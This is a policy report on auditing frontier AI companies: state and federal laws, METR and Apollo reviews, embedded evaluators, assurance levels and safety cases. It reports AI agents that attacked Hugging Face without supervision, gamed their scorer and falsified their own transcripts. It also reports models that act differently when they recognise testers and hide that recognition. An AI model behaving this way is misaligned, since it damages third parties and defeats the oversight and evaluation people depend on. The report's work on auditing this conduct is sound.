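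In New York, the governor's office objected in a memorandum that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". Amendments signed in March 2026 brought it into line with California's law and gave rulemaking and enforcement powers to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill requires each large developer to name three people whom officials can contact and to pay a share of the cost of oversight. From 2028, the office that administers the law must also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. An auditor can start with the named contacts when mapping responsibility, though they needn't be the people who make the decisions.

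Of the three states covered in the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only Illinois requires outside audits by law. It also has rules on what auditors can see, which records to keep and what to publish. California and Virginia have instead addressed who counts as an auditor. California has passed two bills, one to develop standards for auditors and one to set up a register. Once the register exists, only registered auditors may offer or carry out AI audits in the state. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme.

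Congress is considering a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would require audits of the largest AI companies. OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had previously backed state laws but never a federal requirement for outside audits.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns the AI Act's broad duties into steps that an auditor can check. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories commit to write a safety framework, submit a report on each model with systemic risk, and say who inside the company is responsible for managing that risk. This last commitment overlaps almost entirely with Mökander and colleagues' third task.

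### Six companies and a deadline for hiring auditors

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House accord in September 2026, but its four commitments had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed a timetable with the government's AI task force in early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

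An auditor could verify most of this in an afternoon from a contract, an organisation chart and the minutes of one meeting, partly because the commitments require so little. A company could meet the first deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, before any auditing has begun, and the accord sets no date for finishing the audit. The board committee may matter more, because directors can dismiss a chief executive and an outside auditor can't. A committee that asks for evidence will also at least create a record of what it saw.

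### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have counted

Even the most serious AI incident of the summer apparently fell outside California's reporting rules. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
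- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, through certain kinds of conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

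Goyal and colleagues argue that OpenAI didn't have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face because this definition is so narrow. The agents' conduct fits the law well, since they carried out a cyberattack without human supervision. But nobody was hurt, and neither OpenAI nor METR described damage close to $1 billion.

Whether the deception category applies is less clear. Some agents tried to fool the program that scored them, and some falsified entries in their own transcripts. But OpenAI and METR both found that the agents had little interest in deceiving human reviewers. A prosecutor would also have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

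Goyal and colleagues also mention that the definition is limited to behaviour outside an evaluation, but the law's exception for evaluations is narrower than that. It applies only to deception, and only if the test was designed to bring that deception out. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, so the attack probably fell outside the reporting rule because it did too little damage, rather than because it began in a test.

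That is a poor reason to leave it out, because an attack that does limited damage can reveal the same faults as a disaster while there is still time to repair them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policies and concludes that California needs to make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. New York's amending bill uses the same four categories, so its shorter deadline would not have helped here.

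The EU's code comes closer to covering such a case. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, once they know their model was involved, even if nobody died. But nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, and the AI Act mainly governs models on the EU market, so lawyers could still argue over whether the Act applied.

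### Two reviews of the same risk report

Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on 14 August. The section on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, bases its case on eight claims. For example, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from several other kinds of misalignment. It rated the overall risk as low, up from very low in February.

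METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes during Anthropic's checks but changed none of its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

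Such a review can show that an argument has a gap, but not that somebody left an inconvenient fact out of the report, because the reviewers have nothing to compare the report with. METR had more evidence for its November review of a different section, on automated research, because Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. This material allowed METR to show that a public statement sounded more precise than the evidence behind it. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company had shared redacted and unredacted drafts as well as other material.

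The veto matters even though Anthropic didn't use it, because readers can't tell whether published reviews are typical if a company can block bad ones. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and the review's publication is some evidence against that worry in Anthropic's case. But a company that accepts criticism this year could still block it next year. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it, which is hard to dispute on the published terms.

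### When a company meets its own threshold

In its securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations of future models and on "our overall rate of progress". METR had published its assessment of the company's acceleration five days earlier, but there is no public evidence that the assessment prompted the statement.

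Expectations are harder to audit than test results. An auditor would need dated forecasts and a record of who discussed them. In August, the private version of Anthropic's risk report already described an overall acceleration above 2 as plausible. That doesn't mean the company expected it, so the report doesn't show that the company had met the threshold by then. But its view changed between August and November, and only internal records can establish when it changed and who decided that the threshold applied.

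The auditor would also compare versions of the policy. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. A developer may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, especially if the old one was hard to measure, but redefining it is also the easiest way to avoid crossing it. The auditor should apply both versions to the same evidence and see whether only one of them was crossed.

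Mowshowitz relays two criticisms of Anthropic's policies from Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies. Calvin says the safety policy no longer commits Anthropic to slow down or stop by itself if it can't give enough assurance about risk. He also says Anthropic has added a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends both changes as necessary for flexibility.

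The second criticism matters more to an auditor. SB 53 requires a company to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. If a company keeps an ambitious policy for the public and a looser document for regulators, it can break the public policy without violating that requirement, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply. An auditor should name the document used as the standard and check the company against both documents.

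### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

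The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't settle this from the two accounts. A governance auditor would ask for the information policy as it stood at the time, the messages in question, and any instructions the researchers had about dealing with METR. The auditor would also look for staff in other departments who had broken the same policy, and check whether OpenAI had treated them more leniently. If OpenAI had dismissed a salesperson for a similar breach, its account would look stronger.

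The dismissals might have frightened other employees into silence even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. An auditor could count the safety concerns that staff raised in the months before and after, but a fall could mean either that there was less to worry about or that people had stopped reporting. Confidential interviews would help to distinguish between these explanations.

Whatever happened in this case, it points to a gap in SB 53. The law forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It does not list independent evaluators. An employee who told only METR about a danger might therefore have to rely on other laws for protection. Auditors who rely on interviews should want this fixed, because people speak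 less freely when they could lose their jobs for it.

### Do governance audits just reward paperwork?

The main objection to governance audits is that a company can produce excellent documents and still make reckless decisions. Before the explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant, government inspectors mostly checked that the right papers existed. Staff soon learn what auditors ask for, and may then write minutes with the auditor in mind and discuss difficult matters off the record.

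The new laws could make this worse. New York's amending bill allows a penalty when a large developer breaks its own safety framework, so a company's lawyers have a reason to include as few firm promises as possible. A company can be penalized for breaking a promise to delay any release after a failed test, but it faces little risk if it promises only to "consider appropriate measures."

Some causes of an AI system's effects show up only in the developer's decisions. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reported, from Anthropic's own disclosure, that these classifiers did not run on its contractors' 133 million chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Someone testing the public product could have found the classifiers working perfectly, and a study of the model's weights would have shown nothing unusual. To find the gap, an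 auditor would have had to ask which traffic went through the classifiers and who had approved any exceptions. The gap doesn't by itself show that any contractor misused the models.

Weeks before the attack on Hugging Face became public, OpenAI decided to let its hacking test continue, and that decision is another such cause. The model's training may explain why the agents attacked, but not why staff who looked into an alert saw no need to intervene.

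The objection is therefore more a reason to choose audit methods carefully than a reason to reject governance audits. Auditors who accept whatever the company gives them will mostly be evaluating its paperwork. They are harder to mislead if they pick decisions at random and compare what people wrote with automatic records, as in the example with the two test scores.

Having to hand over records can also lead a company to find problems it had missed. Anthropic found the last of its four break-ins while assembling transcripts to share with METR, after its first search had missed that batch of transcripts. An auditor can also run a drill. With the consent of one senior person, the auditor enters an invented test result above the threshold and measures how long it takes to reach somebody who can stop the release. If the result never reaches such a person, the company has a fault that even good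 records would not reveal.

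## How much assurance an audit gives

How much assurance an audit gives depends on which links the auditor examined and how deeply, who the auditor was, and whether the system has changed since. Two auditors can both report that they found no serious problem, yet deserve very different amounts of trust if one spent three weeks sending prompts to a single model and the other spent a year inside the company reading its training logs.

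Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much confidence they support in the auditor's conclusions. A high level doesn't mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
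|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with filters on or off; an organisation chart and written statements | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; some attempts to break the safeguards; a few interviews | Most of what the company says | Possible now |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals; samples of logs and training data; compute and decision records | Repeats some of the company's own tests; interviews staff in several departments; checks that the audited model is the deployed one | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
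| AAL-3: high | Several years | The internals of every model; any record, process or employee | Monitors continuously; reviews major decisions as they happen | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings, for several separately chosen teams | Inspects without warning; tests chips for tampering; pays whistleblowers | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

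Assurance increases most between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and negligence but will probably miss fraud. Auditors at AAL-3 should catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues concede that a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity still shouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and might one day help the United States and China check each other's promises.

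Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all the most advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimated, with what they call great uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year.

A June 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 gives some idea of what conclusions a quick outside check can support. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, with only the access that an outside developer's software would have. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, so the tests couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It relied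 partly on the trend in earlier models and on a little extra information from Anthropic. That judgement is sensible, but if Anthropic's information had been wrong, METR could not have found the error through these tests.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and that researchers often share one connection with a usage cap. A tester who reaches the cap after 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a failure rate below about 0.3%, however good the questions are.

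### Right about the part, wrong about the company

An audit can be correct about everything it examined and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it happens. An auditor may examine a company's safest product while staff use a riskier model internally. The company may change a filter or tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may carry them out when software splits them into many steps. And a company may protect its public service well but not the servers that store the model's weights.

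In each case, somebody has treated a finding about one link as if it applied to another. A report can prevent this by stating what the auditor left out as prominently as what they found. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do, instead of just noting the gap.

### What a second audit adds

Examining several links should raise assurance, but how much it does so depends on whether the audits have the same blind spots. Suppose 100 systems out of every 1,000 are dangerous, every safe system passes, and an audit of training records misses 30% of the dangerous ones. Then 900 safe systems and 30 dangerous ones pass, so the chance that a system is dangerous drops from 10% to 3.2%:

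30 ÷ 930 ≈ 3.2%

Suppose a second audit, this time of behaviour, also misses 30% of dangerous systems. If its misses are independent of the first audit's, it catches all but nine of the 30 systems the first audit missed. If both audits miss the same systems, the second catches none of the 30.

| Share of the first audit's misses that the second also misses | Dangerous systems that pass both | Risk after two passes |
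|---|---|---|
| 100% (same blind spots) | 30 | 3.2% |
| 65% | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| 30% (independent) | 9 | 1.0% |
| 10% (chosen to cover the first audit's weaknesses) | 3 | 0.3% |

The last row is the most useful for planning. A second audit that is strong where the first is weak can add more assurance than an independent one, even if it is no better on average.

More audits can't remove a weakness they all share. If five of the 100 dangerous systems come from developers who falsify the records that every auditor uses, those five pass no matter how many audits there are, and the risk never falls below 5 ÷ 905, or about 0.6%.

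Reliance on the developer's records is probably the most common shared weakness. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk in 2025, Anthropic supplied all the non-public evidence, so the existing documents, written answers and interviews with key employees were not independent sources. Likewise, a compute count, a search of the training data and a governance audit may all start from the company's list of training runs, in which case all three will miss any run left off the list.

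Tests of capability and propensity can both fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, reported that models also behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. Newer models no longer revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. An outside auditor using a company account might therefore get the same unusually careful answers as the company's own testers.

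Two audits with little in common make a good pair only if they concern the same danger. An attempt to steal the weights and a search for poisoned training data probably share few blind spots, but passing the first provides almost no evidence about the risk that the second addresses.

Auditors could measure how much two audits' misses overlap by planting flaws in 100 test models and running both audits on each. If each audit misses the flaws in 30 models and the misses are independent, about nine models should pass both. If 25 pass both, the second audit mostly repeats the first. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones.

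### Joining the links in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. For an AI system, a safety case can combine claims about several links, with an explanation of how the conclusion depends on each.

Suppose a company wants to show that its staff can use a new coding agent for three months without serious damage to the company's servers. It might argue that:

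- **Training:** nothing in training rewarded the agent for attacking other systems.
- **Propensity:** the agent attacked nothing when testers gave it the chance.
- **Access:** the agent can't reach the most important servers.
- **Monitoring:** a monitor would catch an attack in time for somebody to stop it.

If the conclusion needs all four claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is only about 81% (0.95⁴). But the company may be arguing that the access limits would prevent the damage even if the other claims were false. In that case, the claims are layers of protection, and damage can occur only if all of them fail. In a good safety case, the company states which kind of argument it is making, so that an auditor knows what follows if one claim is false.

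Apollo Research is testing a similar set of claims at OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them: training didn't encourage models to subvert their developer's controls, strong tests don't provoke them to do so, they haven't tried it during internal use, and the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. The fourth claim supports the third, because if models could plan subversion undetected, finding no attempts during internal use would be much weaker evidence that there were none.

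On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. By 18 November, OpenAI had adopted safety cases and two required reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The reviews may matter more than the documents because they let someone stop a model from advancing.

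People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, which was the problem with the Nimrod aircraft's safety assessment. An auditor can counter this bias by looking for evidence against each claim. At AAL-2, auditors check most or all parts of a company's safety cases, and at AAL-3 they verify every important part directly.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditors have much to verify yet. Companies don't usually make structured claims that could be clearly disproved, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Safety cases help only with the first problem, by making companies write their claims down. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its alignment tests as described without learning whether training had just taught the model to pass them.

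### Evaluators with desks at the company

Until recently, most outside evaluators tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. It does this work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument follows from the stage of development at which the incident began.

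Amodei promised such access at Anthropic in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made the same pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

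| Evaluator | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | What risks does building Anthropic's models involve? | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Do models try to subvert controls, and would anyone notice? | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
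| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, practice attempts and monitoring records from that run | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can also ask to redact non-public information |
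| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do models' internals reveal during training? | Interpretability researchers using Goodfire's own platform | Mainly advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some published lessons |

In its OpenAI assessment, METR has access to training evidence, which the agreed questions excluded from the Hugging Face investigation. METR also sets its own priorities within the chosen run, but it doesn't have the same freedom to switch to another run if it finds no problems in the first.

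Transluce has published the most explicit terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings, including whatever it can't publish, to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Reporting to the committee is a useful safeguard if the committee acts, but it gives the public no evidence about the internal-only models. Transluce says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027.

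Of the four levels, METR's position at Anthropic is probably closest to AAL-2. METR has some features of AAL-3, such as ongoing access, but it lacks the authority to examine everything, and no separate body checks its work. Transluce's pilot is as short as an AAL-1 audit but gives Transluce some of the internal material of an AAL-2 audit. Neither arrangement could rule out deliberate deception.

### Complaints about OpenAI's terms

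NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to drop quietly.

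OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors get some of its most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

Narrow access matters less when the question is narrow. To find misbehaviour in one training run, METR mainly needs the records of that run. The limits on talking with employees are harder to defend. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee with an embarrassing concern is unlikely to raise it on those terms, so the arrangement is weakest at gathering evidence that company records leave out.

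Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The rule has a reasonable purpose, since casual remarks are often wrong. Apollo Research may disclose a refusal by OpenAI and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule would be much worse without this right, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats such "meta-transparency" rights as essential.

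Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but thinks they don't fulfil Altman's promise, and both views seem right. OpenAI chose credible evaluators and gave them real questions to answer, but the public shouldn't read the evaluators' reports as an account of the whole company.

### What independence requires

An evaluator's independence depends partly on how it is paid. An evaluator whose fee depends on a favourable result is useless, and even a fixed fee can bias one who hopes for more work. Financial auditors commonly treat a client who provides 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to independence. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a threshold soon, because there are so few companies to audit. They want research into other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

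Some evaluators have avoided the problem by not charging. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and METR took no payment for its November assessment of Anthropic. In August, METR reported that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it probably doesn't need a developer's fees, but it still needs a developer's permission to audit its systems.

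Friendships between auditors and the staff they audit are harder to regulate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and join the staff for Friday drinks find it hard to criticise people who have almost become friends. The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges adds that METR and the companies were already close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

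Chiodo says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are useless without anyone to explain them. Being close to a company helps an auditor understand it but can also make the auditor reluctant to condemn it. Excluding everyone with friends in the industry would leave few qualified people, so Brundage and colleagues accept some departures from normal practice if auditors disclose and justify them. For instance, somebody who recently left a developer could do a specific technical task without leading the audit. Companies could also rotate evaluators, and a second team that never enters the building could review their conclusions.

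The other dispute is over redaction. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety", while Amodei says Anthropic can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment but left the main conclusions unchanged. METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice of interpretation as well as its word that the evidence exists.

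AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and that no AI company own them, govern them or do other significant business with them. It also asks each company to use several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. Goodfire's role fits these conditions least well. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. That work may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as another independent opinion.

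Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires independent assessments without defining who is qualified, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could apparently hire a firm that had helped design the safeguards under review. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

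### Whether anyone acts on the findings

An audit that finds a danger gives no assurance that the company has fixed it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 1,120 findings in those reports, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), there was no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a model change or a new safeguard, that the company attributed to the finding.

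Governments did little in response to adverse findings. The researchers traced some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure is a fair measure of how little assurance the public gets from these reports, because a customer or regulator can't rely on a repair that nobody has disclosed. It isn't an estimate of how many dangers companies ignored, since a company may fix a fault quietly or announce a safeguard without crediting the outsiders who prompted it. The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up, like those in the food and aviation industries. An audit report could set a deadline for the company's response and name the test that the auditor will repeat afterwards.

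Companies need some time before publication if a finding would help attackers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems first. A delay with a fixed end is reasonable, but a company that can keep extending the delay can effectively block publication.

### When a finding expires

An audit describes a system at one time, and developers keep changing their systems. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a developer changes the system enough to undermine a given conclusion. The chance that the conclusion still applies is about 51% after a quarter, 26% after six months and 7% after a year. Desai praises AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, for retesting every quarter, which is much better than once a year. But at this rate of change, about half the conclusions would be out of date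 by the next test.

Brundage and colleagues would time reviews of each link in the causal chain according to how often it changes. Governance changes slowly, so a deep review once or twice a year may be enough. A training run, a release or an incident should each trigger a separate review. Filters, tools and user behaviour can change daily, so only automatic monitoring can keep up.

A conclusion should lapse when its assumptions fail, but one change doesn't have to cancel everything, because different findings depend on different links.

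| Change | Findings that lapse | Findings that usually survive |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, even from a short round of fine-tuning | Capabilities, propensities and internal structure | Who can stop a release |
| New system prompt, filter or database | How often the system refuses or fails | What the network's weights contain |
| New tool or permission | What the system can do now and what it could reach | Where the training data came from |
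| New safety policy, or the head of safety leaves | Who can stop a release | Test results for the current system |
| Serious incident | Any finding that the incident contradicts, and others based on the same evidence | Depends on the cause |

A finding can also go out of date when the developer has changed nothing. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that made a language model carry out multi-step plans. No audit of the underlying model had tested for this, because people assumed that a model that only wrote text couldn't do it. Similarly, a model that is no help to a bioterrorist today might become useful once somebody releases better biological design software. New outside tools, or a new method of bringing out hidden abilities, should therefore trigger a new capability test.

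Manheim and colleagues conclude that fixed auditing standards also go out of date, and propose a permanent board to revise them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors.

Nobody has yet agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit. Any threshold has to allow for small changes that add up. Suppose a developer compares each update with the previous version and orders a new audit if the failure rate has risen by more than 25%. Ten updates that each raise it by 20% would not trigger an audit, but together they would make failures about six times as common (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). The developer should therefore compare each update with the last fully audited version instead. The auditor also needs a way to learn about updates that the developer considers too small to mention.
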